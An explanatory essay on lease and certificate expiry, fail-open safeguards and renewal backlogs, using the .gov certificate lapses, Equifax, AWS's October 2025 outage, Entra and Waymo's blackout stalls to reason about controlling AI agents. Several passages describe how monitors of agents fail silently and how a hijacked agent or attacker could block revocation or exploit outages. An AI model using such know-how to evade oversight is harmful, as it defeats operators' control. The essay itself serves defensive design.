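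Both outcomes could harm users. *Tracing Soon-to-Expire Federal .gov Certificates with CT Monitors*, by Fisher and McMillion of the internet company Cloudflare, points out that people looking for help after a natural disaster might not be able to reach a government site. Where users could click through the warnings, they might learn to dismiss them, even when an attacker really is impersonating the site. Netcraft preferred blocking access, because security is arguably better than usability when a site can't have both. That seems right for a payment portal, but for a page of emergency advice, where readers don't enter any information, losing the page is probably the greater harm.

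The expired certificates were false triggers, as far as anyone reported. The sites had the same content as before, and Netcraft warned of opportunities for attackers but described no attack. It is less clear how many of the lapses the shutdown caused. The Justice Department certificate expired on 17 December, five days before the shutdown began. Netcraft also cited Berkeley Lab, which let a certificate lapse even though the shutdown didn't affect it. Organisations forget renewals in ordinary times too, and Netcraft gave no figure for a normal month. The shutdown may have affected how long the lapses lasted as much as how many there were.

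Fisher and McMillion inferred that the agencies either renewed these certificates by hand or had to pay for them. They also showed that anyone could have predicted the lapses. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, and in 90 minutes their program searched more than a billion of them for .gov certificates due to expire within two months. They then checked whether each site was still using the old certificate. An operator who expects to be away can likewise list the leases that will end during the absence and renew them before leaving, whereas an automated detector cuts off a service without such notice.

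### How many leases lapse in an absence

Suppose an organisation has many leases with the same term T, the end dates are evenly spread, and staff renew each lease at the last moment. On the day the staff leave, the time remaining on the leases is spread evenly between zero and T. If the staff stay away for a time A, every lease with less than A remaining will lapse. For an absence shorter than the term, the share that lapses is therefore

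A / T

If staff are away for at least as long as the lease term, all leases lapse. The shutdown lasted 35 days, long enough to end 39 per cent of 90-day leases and all 30-day leases.

Renewing early makes a large difference. If staff renew each lease when it still has a time r to run, then no lease has less than r remaining when they leave. The share that lapses becomes

(A − r) / (T − r)

or zero if r is at least as long as the absence. For 90-day leases renewed 30 days early, this is 5/60, or about 8 per cent.

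The table applies both formulas to a 35-day absence. Most of the terms are past, present or future limits for web certificates.

| Term | Share lapsed if renewed at the last moment | Share lapsed if renewed with a third of the term left |
|---|---|---|
| 825 days | 4.2% | 0% |
| 200 days | 17.5% | 0% |
| 100 days | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| 90 days | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| 47 days | 74.5% | 61.7% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |
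| 160 hours | 100% | 100% |

Long certificate terms probably prevented a much worse failure. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) had recently cut the maximum term for new certificates from 39 months to 825 days. If every .gov certificate had run for 825 days, about 4 per cent would have lapsed during a 35-day absence, even if staff normally renewed each one just before it expired. With 47-day certificates renewed the same way, about three-quarters would have lapsed.

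The formulas assume that the certificates' end dates are evenly spread. An agency that bought all its certificates in the same week would lose either nearly all of them or none, depending on when the staff left. The formulas also assume that nobody renews anything during the absence, so they give an upper estimate for an office that keeps a few people on duty.

### Equifax's expired certificate

At the credit bureau Equifax, an expired certificate disabled a safeguard but left the service running. In 2017, attackers broke into the company's online portal for consumer disputes. The breach affected 148 million people, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018). Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. Much of that traffic was encrypted, and after the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected.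 A security specialist told TechTarget that the device probably needed the certificate to decrypt the traffic.

The attack lasted 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). When Equifax replaced the certificate on 29 July 2017, its staff immediately noticed suspicious traffic. The House committee found that the device had been inactive for 19 months. *Attackers Made 9,000 Unauthorized Database Queries in Equifax Hack*, an article reposted by BreachExchange that draws on a report by Congress's audit office, instead dates the expiry to 10 months before the breach. On either account, the device had stopped monitoring traffic months before the attack began. CyberScoop also reported the committee's finding that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

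The fault at Equifax was hard to notice because the device failed open, letting through traffic it couldn't read. Customers could still use the portal, so nobody had a reason to complain. When a .gov site went down, its visitors knew at once, and outsiders were soon publishing counts. If the Equifax device had blocked all traffic it couldn't read, the portal would have gone down on the day the certificate expired, and somebody would probably have fixed it within hours.

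A program that monitors an AI agent may also need its own credential to read the agent's logs or decrypt its traffic. If that credential expires, the monitor detects nothing while the operators assume it still works. One remedy is to renew the agent's lease only if the monitor has recently shown that it can read the agent's activity. Forgetting to renew the monitor's credential would then stop even a harmless agent, but it would also alert the operators to the lapse.

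### Revocation checks that fail open

A site's certificate may not expire until months after its private key is stolen, so certificate authorities can also revoke certificates early. For years, browsers usually checked for revocation by querying a server run by the certificate authority. If no response came, a browser could either reject the certificate (hard-fail, or failing closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or failing open).

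For *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, the Chrome engineer Adam Langley tested how browsers responded when revocation checks failed. He placed a program between the browser and the network that answered every check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only removed a mark that it normally showed for a higher grade of certificate. Chrome showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore, although on some systems it refused to connect to sites that insisted on secure connections. He later changed that behaviour.

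Browser makers had practical reasons to fail open. Hotel wifi often blocks all outside traffic until the guest logs in on a secure page, and a browser that insisted on completing the revocation check (hard-fail) couldn't show that page. Under hard-fail, an outage at a large certificate authority would also take down much of the web. Langley added in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that this would make the authorities' servers a target, since an attacker could disable every site that relied on one by knocking it out.

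Langley argued against soft-fail because an attacker who can use a stolen key can usually block the revocation check too. To use the key, the attacker must intercept traffic between the victim and the real site, perhaps by running a fake hotspot. If the attacker also blocks the check, the browser accepts the revoked certificate. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it may work 99 per cent of the time but fails in the 1 per cent when the user needs it.

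One possible exception is an attacker close to the website's own servers, who can intercept the site's traffic but not the victim's connection to the certificate authority. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work in this case, but by 2014 he had concluded that it usually wouldn't. The authority's replies are signed and stay valid for several days, so the attacker can save a reply from before the revocation and present it with the certificate. An attacker who controls the site can also pass the ownership test at another authority and get a new certificate. Langley accepted that soft-fail helps with signed software, because someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually doesn't control the victim's network and would find it much harder to block the check.

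An operator who measured these checks on an ordinary day would find that they nearly always worked, but against an attacker who controls the network, the detection rate d in the expected-value comparison above is close to zero. For an AI agent, the relevant test is whether revocation still works when the agent, or somebody who has hijacked it, is trying to disrupt the connection to the revocation service.

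Chrome switched to a different method, in which Google compiles a list of important revocations and sends it to browsers in advance through the update system. An attacker can defeat the list only by blocking a victim's updates continuously from the time of the revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check during an attack. However, a list small enough to send to every user cannot include every revoked certificate.

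A recent case shows how fast browsers can block dangerous certificates. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that the Indian certificate authority eMudhra had created eight certificates with keys so weak that anyone could have used them to forge certificates for any website. One key was the number 4. According to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*, Chrome and Firefox blocked all eight within hours. Apple took until 19 October and Microsoft until 20 October, and software that doesn't receive block lists remained exposed. Browser users didn't have to do anything, but the block still depended on the researcher finding the flaw and on engineers at Google and Mozilla verifying it on a Saturday evening.

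Revocation can also cut off harmless sites. In the same month, the certificate authority GoDaddy revoked 404,607 certificates it had issued incorrectly. Mozilla's public incident record, *GoDaddy*, attributes the error to certificate profiles that did not conform to the company's published policy. GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that some Gibraltar government sites might be unreachable or show security warnings while the government's IT department installed replacements. If that department had been on furlough, the affected sites would have stayed that way until staff returned.

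### Shorter terms

In 2011, Langley preferred certificates that lasted only a few days, with no separate revocation system. To revoke a certificate, the authority would stop renewing it. An authority could be offline for six hours without anyone noticing, because certificates would lapse only if an outage lasted days.

The industry has been moving in this direction. Under CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the maximum term falls in stages from 398 days to 47. The forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software makers. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, along with 25 certificate authorities, and five authorities abstained. The ballot text gives several reasons, including that revocation services are unreliable while browsers enforce expiry dates with great reliability. The dates appear in CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*:

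| From | Maximum term |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The limit is therefore still 200 days in late 2026. Certificates from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, last 90 days by default, and its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* sets out reductions to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. Since January 2026, customers have also been able to choose certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these the default, because not every customer is ready for them.

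A shorter term reduces the maximum exposure but leaves less time to repair a broken renewal. Let's Encrypt considers it acceptable to renew a certificate about two-thirds of the way through its term. On that schedule, a 90-day certificate leaves 30 days to notice and fix a fault, a 45-day certificate leaves 15, and a 160-hour certificate leaves about 53 hours. If the renewal program breaks on a Friday evening before a long weekend, the 160-hour certificate could expire before anyone is back at work.

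Some certificate authorities worried about the effect on less capable customers. The Taiwanese authority TWCA, which abstained, called the cut from 100 days to 47 too drastic. In its voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that sites unable to automate renewals might give up secure connections altogether. Browsers show a much milder warning for an insecure site than for an expired certificate, so owners who struggle with renewals have a reason to do this. Similarly, a team tired of expiring leases could give its AI agent a permanent key. Certificate-related outages were already common before the shorter terms took effect. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a survey by the security company CyberArk in which 72 per cent of organisations had suffered at least one in the previous year. CyberArk sells tools for managing certificates,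 which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

### Automatic renewal

Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day lifetime for its certificates in 2015 as a compromise. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, this was short enough to push site owners towards automation and long enough that they could still renew by hand. Let's Encrypt now recommends against manual renewal. To get a certificate, an applicant has to prove control of the domain, often by publishing a new code in the domain's public records each time. In October 2025, the CA/Browser Forum approved a method that removes this repeated step by letting the owner publish one record and leave it in place for all later renewals.

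Automatic renewal would have been a good solution for the .gov sites because it could have continued through the shutdown with every web administrator at home. Fisher and McMillion recommended it for that reason. But an automatic renewal shows that the program is running and that the requester controls the domain, and like a heartbeat signal, it doesn't show that a person still approves.

In September 2026, attackers broke into the registries that run the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and changed the records of some Google and YouTube addresses there. According to Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks*, this let them obtain at least 12 certificates for those addresses, because the automatic test checks control of a domain rather than ownership. Certificate authorities had revoked all 12 by 1 October. Akamai judged that the certificate system "behaved largely as designed".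 With a six-day term, each certificate would have expired quickly, but the attackers could have renewed it for as long as they controlled the records.

A stolen key can also outlast a short certificate lifetime. Langley pointed out that a site can renew its certificate without changing its private key. Sites present their certificates to every visitor, so if the key stays the same, the thief can download the new certificate and keep impersonating the site. Expiry then stops the thief only after somebody discovers the theft and replaces the key. Deochake's heartbeats have the same limitation.

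The certificate rules limit the age of the evidence behind a renewal separately from the length of the certificate, and the same separation would help with agents. In late 2026 a certificate authority may rely on a check of domain control that is up to 200 days old, and from March 2029 the limit will be 10 days. A 47-day certificate issued when the check was 10 days old would then rest on evidence 57 days old when it expired. For an agent, the evidence could be the owner's 30-day approval described above.

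If approvals lasted 30 days, all of an agency's agents would lose their authority during another 35-day shutdown, even those approved on the last working day. If approvals lasted 90 days and staff renewed them 30 days early, about 92 per cent of the agents would keep working throughout, including any that had started to misbehave. The agency could also extend expired approvals until its staff returned, but then staff absence alone would no longer stop any agent. The 90-day approval may be worth the risk for an agent that pays benefits, but it probably isn't for one that can change other agents' permissions.

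## The October 2025 AWS outage and the choice to extend expired sessions

During the government shutdown, the systems that issued web certificates kept running, but some of the people who renewed the certificates had gone home. When Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in October 2025, its engineers started work immediately, but a program that renewed leases on its servers had lost access to a database it needed. The leases expired, and when the database came back, there were too many to renew at the same time.

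The outage hit AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia. According to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 pm the next day. An earlier Amazon timeline gives 3:01 pm as the time all services returned to normal.

### The empty address record

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and network addresses. To keep DynamoDB's entries up to date, AWS runs a planner program that regularly produces a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of a second program, the enactor, that write the lists into the directory.

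Before an enactor applies a list, it checks once that the list is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October one enactor made this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another enactor applied a much newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the other enactor deleted while it was in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

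The enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the enactor acted on it. A version check just before the write, like the one Shajari proposes for queued trades, would probably have stopped the overwrite.

Engineers traced the fault to DynamoDB's addresses by 12:38 am and restored them all by 2:25 am. If the outage had ended then, it would have lasted two hours and 37 minutes.

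### Servers that lost their leases

EC2, another AWS service, rents out virtual machines that run on Amazon's physical servers. A manager program holds a lease on each server, and to keep the lease it has to complete a check with the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB. They began failing at 11:48 pm, and the leases gradually timed out.

The safe state was mild because virtual machines that were already running kept running, and AWS only refused to start new ones on servers without a lease. Customers who asked for a new machine got an insufficient capacity error, even though the servers were healthy.

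An AI agent on one of the running machines would have kept going too. It might have been harder to stop, because a server without a lease needed a new one before its virtual machines could change state. AWS gives shutdowns and reboots as examples of actions the lease helps track. An operator might have had to wait to stop an agent by shutting down its machine, though some machines did terminate during the outage. A safeguard for agents should therefore also cut off their credentials, preferably through a service that doesn't use the same database.

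When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 am, the manager began to set up new leases. It had so many servers to process that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established recovery procedure and tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's host machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again. Restoring the leases took just over three hours, longer than the database fault that had ended them.

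The recovery then overloaded the program that sends new virtual machines the network settings they need to communicate. A backlog of these settings had built up overnight, and many new machines started without a working connection until it cleared at 10:36 am. Engineers began to relax the limits on requests at 11:23 am, and EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 pm.

Amazon Redshift, a service for analysing large databases, handled expiry more harshly. Its machines hold credentials that need regular refreshing, and if a credential expires, an automatic process replaces the machine. During the outage, new machines couldn't start, so the replacements stalled and customers couldn't use the affected databases. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 26 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's addresses. An agent system that responds to an expired lease by restarting the agent from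 a clean copy could get stuck in the same way if the outage also disables the service it needs for the restart.

### The arithmetic of a renewal backlog

AWS did not publish the number of servers or the speed of the manager, but a simple model explains how such a collapse can happen. Suppose N leases have expired and all N holders request a new one at the same moment. The issuer handles μ requests per second in order of arrival, and each request times out after τ seconds. The number that succeed before the rest time out is

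μτ

The other N − μτ holders try again, and their new requests join the back of the queue. If the issuer discards the requests that have timed out, it completes another μτ requests every τ seconds and clears the whole backlog in N/μ seconds. If it still processes them, it spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for, while the new requests behind them also time out.

In a hypothetical system, there are 30,000 leases with ten-minute terms, the issuer handles 100 requests per second, and the timeout is 30 seconds. In normal operation the leases need 50 renewals per second, half the issuer's capacity. After an outage, if the issuer doesn't discard old requests, the queue develops as follows.

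| Time since the issuer returned | Leases renewed | Timed-out requests in the queue | Live requests in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 30 s | 3,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| 60 s | 3,000 | 51,000 | 27,000 |
| 90 s | 3,000 | 75,000 | 27,000 |

After the first 30 seconds, no more leases are granted. The issuer is working at full speed, but the queue grows by 24,000 requests every 30 seconds. The 3,000 lease holders have to renew within ten minutes, but their requests join the back of the same queue, so eventually no leases are left.

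This collapse happens when the backlog N is larger than 2μτ. The issuer reaches the first retry after N/μ seconds, but the retries time out at 2τ, so with a larger backlog it never reaches a live request again. Here the threshold is 6,000, so a backlog of 5,000 would clear without help. The model often overstates the problem, because it assumes that holders retry immediately and that a timed-out request takes as long to process as a live one. Still, a test with a few thousand agents could pass even though the full system would lock up.

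If the issuer discards old requests, the same 30,000 leases take only five minutes to renew. Restarting the manager's hosts had a similar effect at AWS because it cleared the queue.

### Ways to prevent the backlog

One remedy is for each holder to wait a random time before requesting a lease. If 30,000 holders spread their requests over ten minutes, about 50 arrive per second, well within the issuer's capacity. However, some healthy agents then wait almost ten minutes for a lease they could have had sooner. Holders usually have no count of how many others are waiting, so a common rule is to double the average wait after each failed request. The lease terms need some random variation too. Otherwise, leases that the issuer renewed in one five-minute burst will all come due for renewal in another burst ten minutes later.

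Random spacing relies on the holders to follow the rule, and a misbehaving agent may not. The issuer can enforce a rate limit itself. In the example, it could refuse any new request once 3,000 are waiting, since it can't finish more than that within 30 seconds. Every request it accepts then succeeds, and the others get an immediate refusal instead of a timeout. AWS planned a similar limit, based on queue length, for the systems that distribute network settings. But after the servers had their leases back, many customers still couldn't start machines because of the limits that engineers had imposed during the recovery.

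During the outage, AWS slowed down background jobs on Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, to protect requests where somebody was waiting for an answer. An issuer of agent leases could similarly use a priority queue to renew the lease of an agent that dispatches ambulances before less urgent ones. If 2,000 of the 30,000 leases in the example have priority, the issuer renews all of them in the first 20 seconds. Somebody has to assign the priorities before an outage and keep the list outside the agents' control, because otherwise any agent could claim to be urgent.

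Gray and Cheriton's broadcast renewals and Deochake's shared heartbeats avoid individual requests, which makes recovery much faster. But a broadcast also renews the leases of any misbehaving agents the issuer has not already excluded.

Longer leases would also have helped. If every server lease had at least 157 minutes left at 11:48 pm, none would have lapsed before DynamoDB returned. Leases that long carry little risk for hardware, but they would leave an agent's permissions open to misuse for more than two and a half hours.

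### Health checks that removed working capacity

The same outage set off a second automatic mechanism, a failure detector. AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads incoming traffic across many machines, and a separate system regularly tests each machine and takes any that fail out of service. From 5:30 am, this system was removing healthy machines, which caused connection errors for some customers.

Because of the backlog of network settings, the health checker brought new virtual machines into service before their settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the machine and everything behind it worked. Machines left the address directory after a failed check and returned if the next one succeeded. These were false triggers, because the health checker could not distinguish a broken machine from one whose network connection wasn't ready.

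The alternating results also increased the load on the health checker until its tests ran late. This triggered automatic failover, which takes all of a load balancer's capacity in one zone (a separate group of data centres) out of service. Suppose a service runs in three zones, each able to carry half the normal traffic. It can still handle all its traffic after one false failover, but only half after two. AWS reported connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small.

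Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and at 9:36 am engineers switched automatic failover off, which restored all the healthy capacity and ended the errors. They left failover off until 2:09 pm, so for four and a half hours the load balancers would not have moved traffic away from a zone that had really failed. That was a reasonable choice when false triggers were frequent and real failures were rare, but engineers had to be available to make it.

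From 7:04 am, the mistaken removals also led to the shutdown of machines that Lambda needed, and EC2 still couldn't supply enough replacements. Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, depended on both the load balancers and Lambda. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some call-centre staff couldn't sign in.

After the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks cause a failover. In the expected-value comparison above, this reduces C, the harm from a false trigger, without making the detector more accurate. A similar limit for agents might let a detector suspend at most 10 per cent of them in an hour without human confirmation. But when many agents go wrong together, the limit leaves most of them running. This matters less for load balancers, because a broken machine usually just fails to answer, while a misbehaving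 agent can do damage. It would be safer to cap only full suspensions and let the detector put any number of agents into read-only mode.

### When the credential issuer is down

The outage also disrupted AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. The service had errors and delays for 88 minutes starting at 11:51 pm, and again for 88 minutes starting at 8:31 am. An agent with a one-hour credential would have had to renew it during each period. Some renewal requests may have succeeded, since AWS reported errors rather than a complete failure. Until 1:25 am, many customers also had trouble signing in to the website for managing AWS services, so a person trying to restore an agent's access might have failed too.

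AWS's support site had a safeguard against this type of failure, but it didn't work. The site gets information about customers' accounts from another system, and AWS had designed it to skip this step if that system gave no successful response. During the outage, the system returned invalid data instead. The site accepted the data and blocked legitimate customers from their support cases until 2:40 am. Rules about failing open or closed normally cover a checking service that doesn't respond, but designers also need a rule for one that returns incorrect data.

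### How Microsoft Entra extends sessions

Many organisations use Microsoft Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, to sign people in to their software. It can both end access early and extend it during an outage.

After a person signs in, Entra issues an access token that must be renewed periodically. Normally, a change in the person's circumstances would affect their access only at the next renewal, up to an hour later. Continuous access evaluation shortens this delay by letting Entra revoke a session in near real time, or within minutes for the email service Exchange Online (Virtualization Review, 2026). Entra can also re-evaluate access if, for example, somebody takes a laptop from the office to a café with public wifi. According to Microsoft's documentation for AI agents, Entra reapplies the organisation's rules for granting access, called Conditional Access policies, at each request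 for a token, usually when the old one expires or when a critical event occurs.

Since 2021, a backup service has taken over when an outage stops Entra from processing renewals in the usual way. It uses records that it copies while the main service is healthy. These can be up to three days old, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *How Microsoft Aims to Cure Azure AD Authentication Problems* (2021). If a person's current session appears in the records, the backup service issues a new token and the session continues. It refuses new sessions because it has no record of them. Microsoft said that more than 90 per cent of sign-in requests come from existing sessions, so most users might not notice an outage.

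Microsoft's documentation sets out the outcomes:

| Situation during an outage | Does the backup service grant access? |
|---|---|
| New session | No |
| Existing session, no access policies | Yes |
| Existing session, requirements met earlier | Yes |
| Existing session, requirements not met earlier | Depends on "resilience defaults" |

The requirements include things like a second proof of identity. Resilience defaults are the rules for conditions that the backup service can't check. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory* explains that the service can still check a user's network address and device type, and it applies policies about these in real time. It can't do this for a sign-in's risk score or a person's membership of an administrative role. An administrator can switch off resilience defaults for a particular policy, but the affected users may then lose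 access during an outage.

Extending expired sessions is a compromise between failing open and failing closed. The backup service doesn't admit unknown users, and it still enforces the rules it can check. It also avoids much of the renewal backlog, because the extended sessions don't all need replacing when the main service returns.

Microsoft describes these extensions in terms of users' sessions, but they could plausibly keep agents working too, because when an agent requests a token on behalf of a user, the token's subject is the user. Microsoft also says that an agent typically needs a separate token for each resource it calls. An agent with five tools may therefore need five renewals, and a thousand such agents would add 5,000 requests to a backlog.

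### Outages that are part of an attack

Both choices give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. If expired sessions end, an attacker can stop an organisation's agents by taking the issuer offline for longer than the lease term. Langley feared a similar attack on websites under hard-fail.

If the backup service extends sessions, an outage helps an attacker who has already stolen one. Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's session on Monday morning and disables the main service at noon. The session might have ended within the hour, but the backup service can now extend it using Monday's records, perhaps for as long as three days. Staff may notice the theft and remove the administrator's role, but the backup service can't check role membership in real time, and changes to groups don't work during the outage. Suspicious behaviour by the attacker may not end the session either, because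 the backup service can't evaluate a new risk score.

Microsoft has partly reduced this danger. The backup service tracks security events that affect a user's access, including any that Entra detects just before an outage. If the staff discover the theft at 11:55, a revocation can still take effect during the outage. The attacker therefore has to cause the outage before anyone notices the stolen session.

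The choice between the two comes down to a short comparison. Let q be the chance that an attacker holds one of the sessions and exploits the outage, H the extra harm that the extension would let the attacker do, and C the cost of stopping everything until the issuer returns. Extending the sessions is better when

q · H < C

C is not multiplied by a probability because ending the sessions stops the service whether or not there is an attack. Suppose C is 200 and H is 1,000, in arbitrary units, for an agent that processes benefit payments. Extending its session is then better unless the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. For an agent that can change other agents' permissions, C might be only 20, because most of its work can wait, and H might be 10,000, which lowers the limit to 0.2 per cent. An organisation that uses both agents should extend the first one's session and end the second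 one's. Entra's setting for individual policies allows this kind of distinction for users.

q is hard to estimate, and it also depends on whether the organisation extends sessions. If attackers know that it does so automatically, anyone who has stolen a session gains more from an outage. The October 2025 outage was an accident, as most outages probably are, but its first symptoms were failed connections, which an attack could also produce. AWS took 50 minutes to find the cause, which is too late for a program that had to decide within seconds whether to extend a session.

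An extension can also be narrower than the original permission. The backup service could extend the right to read and let the right to make payments lapse, which greatly lowers H. The attacker could still copy data for the length of the outage. For permissions that expose confidential records, reading may account for most of H, in which case ending the session would be safer.

### Microsoft's controls for agents

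In autumn 2026 Microsoft announced controls that would apply both leases and detectors to AI agents. The company's head of identity, Abdo (2026), introduced them on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Rayani (2026) returned to the subject on 5 November in a monthly update, *What's new in Microsoft Security*, and a preview of one control appeared in Entra later that month.

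Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) gives the clearest account of the design. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only until the task ends. The agent can't obtain authority that its user lacks. Dynamic Agent Risk combines signals from the agent's activity, the network and other sources to assess how much harm the agent could do and whether its actions are drifting from what the user intended. Dynamic Conditional Access then restricts the agent according to that risk.

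The system restricts the agent in steps. It can block writing but still allow reading, limit the agent's data or network connections, shorten or revoke a lease, or require a person's approval. At the highest levels of risk, it can isolate or stop the agent. In Microsoft's example, an agent that handles expense claims comes across suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job. The system could stop it from approving claims but let it keep reviewing them. A false trigger would then only delay some expense payments.

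How well this would work without staff depends on what needs a person's approval. An agent that needs approval for a payment can't make it while everyone is away, but if a safeguard needs approval before it can restrict the agent, the agent stays free to act. Microsoft's designs include both kinds of approval. Perception, a security platform the company launched on 17 November, can start a planned response automatically when an incident meets preset conditions. But Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that security teams must approve high-impact actions. These would presumably include shutting down an agent that thousands of customers depend on.

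The preview was still far from the full design. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes a trial of it in a test account on 17 November. The new page is meant to find and correct excessive agent permissions, and it also lets administrators forbid combinations of roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Many resource types were unsupported. A group that can hold administrative roles showed "Not applicable", and some applications showed "Unable to check". Bradley also noted that the page alone does not demonstrate the whole process of detecting risk and restricting access. In December, Microsoft (2026) added a preview of time-limited access to roles within applications, as an alternative to permanent access.

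Neither Help Net Security's account nor Bradley's test includes a rate of false triggers or missed detections, so it is too early to say whether the detector would be worth using. When Entra itself is down, its backup service can't evaluate the risk of a sign-in in real time, and a risk score for agents that draws on many more sources could be even harder to keep current. An organisation can test the effect of an outage in advance by cutting a harmless agent off from the risk service and recording whether its permissions shrink, lapse at the end of the task or stay as they were.

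## Waymo's robotaxis in the December 2025 San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stood in the road waiting for answers from an overloaded team of people, much as servers in the AWS outage two months earlier had waited for leases from an overloaded program. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 1,000 taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

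### The confirmation rule

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. During the December blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion.

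Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and workers took longer to answer. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until a worker answers, so the rule fails closed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service in most of the city the next day.

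Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars.

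The figures don't give a failure rate for dark signals, because some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and Waymo did not say how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a long wait. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

Lost connections may have contributed too. Axios reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and people in the industry suggested to LightSource that this could have cut cars off from remote staff. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Adding staff would have shortened a queue of requests but couldn't have helped cars that had no signal.

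### Blocked emergency crews

The city's transport agency described the effects on emergency services in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers some kinds of incident badly undercounted, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Seven incidents involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one of the blocked vehicles lost 41 minutes. Three incidents affected the fire department:

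- Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city had sent driverless-car companies messages to avoid the area.

The first incident happened well before 5 pm, so the surge that Waymo describes can't explain it.

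Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's emergency operators were handling about 40 per cent more calls than usual. At the March hearing, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests for remote help.

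Suspending the service depended on people too. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a records investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had difficulty reaching Waymo. He eventually wrote to its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, demanding that the company stop the service, and it did. But refusing new passengers does not move cars already stuck at junctions, and the city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

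### How the queue grows

At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, the cars send an average of ten requests a minute, for reasons unrelated to one another. The number in any one minute would usually be between 4 and 16 and would almost never reach 40. An operator with years of such records could reasonably conclude that 20 workers are plenty.

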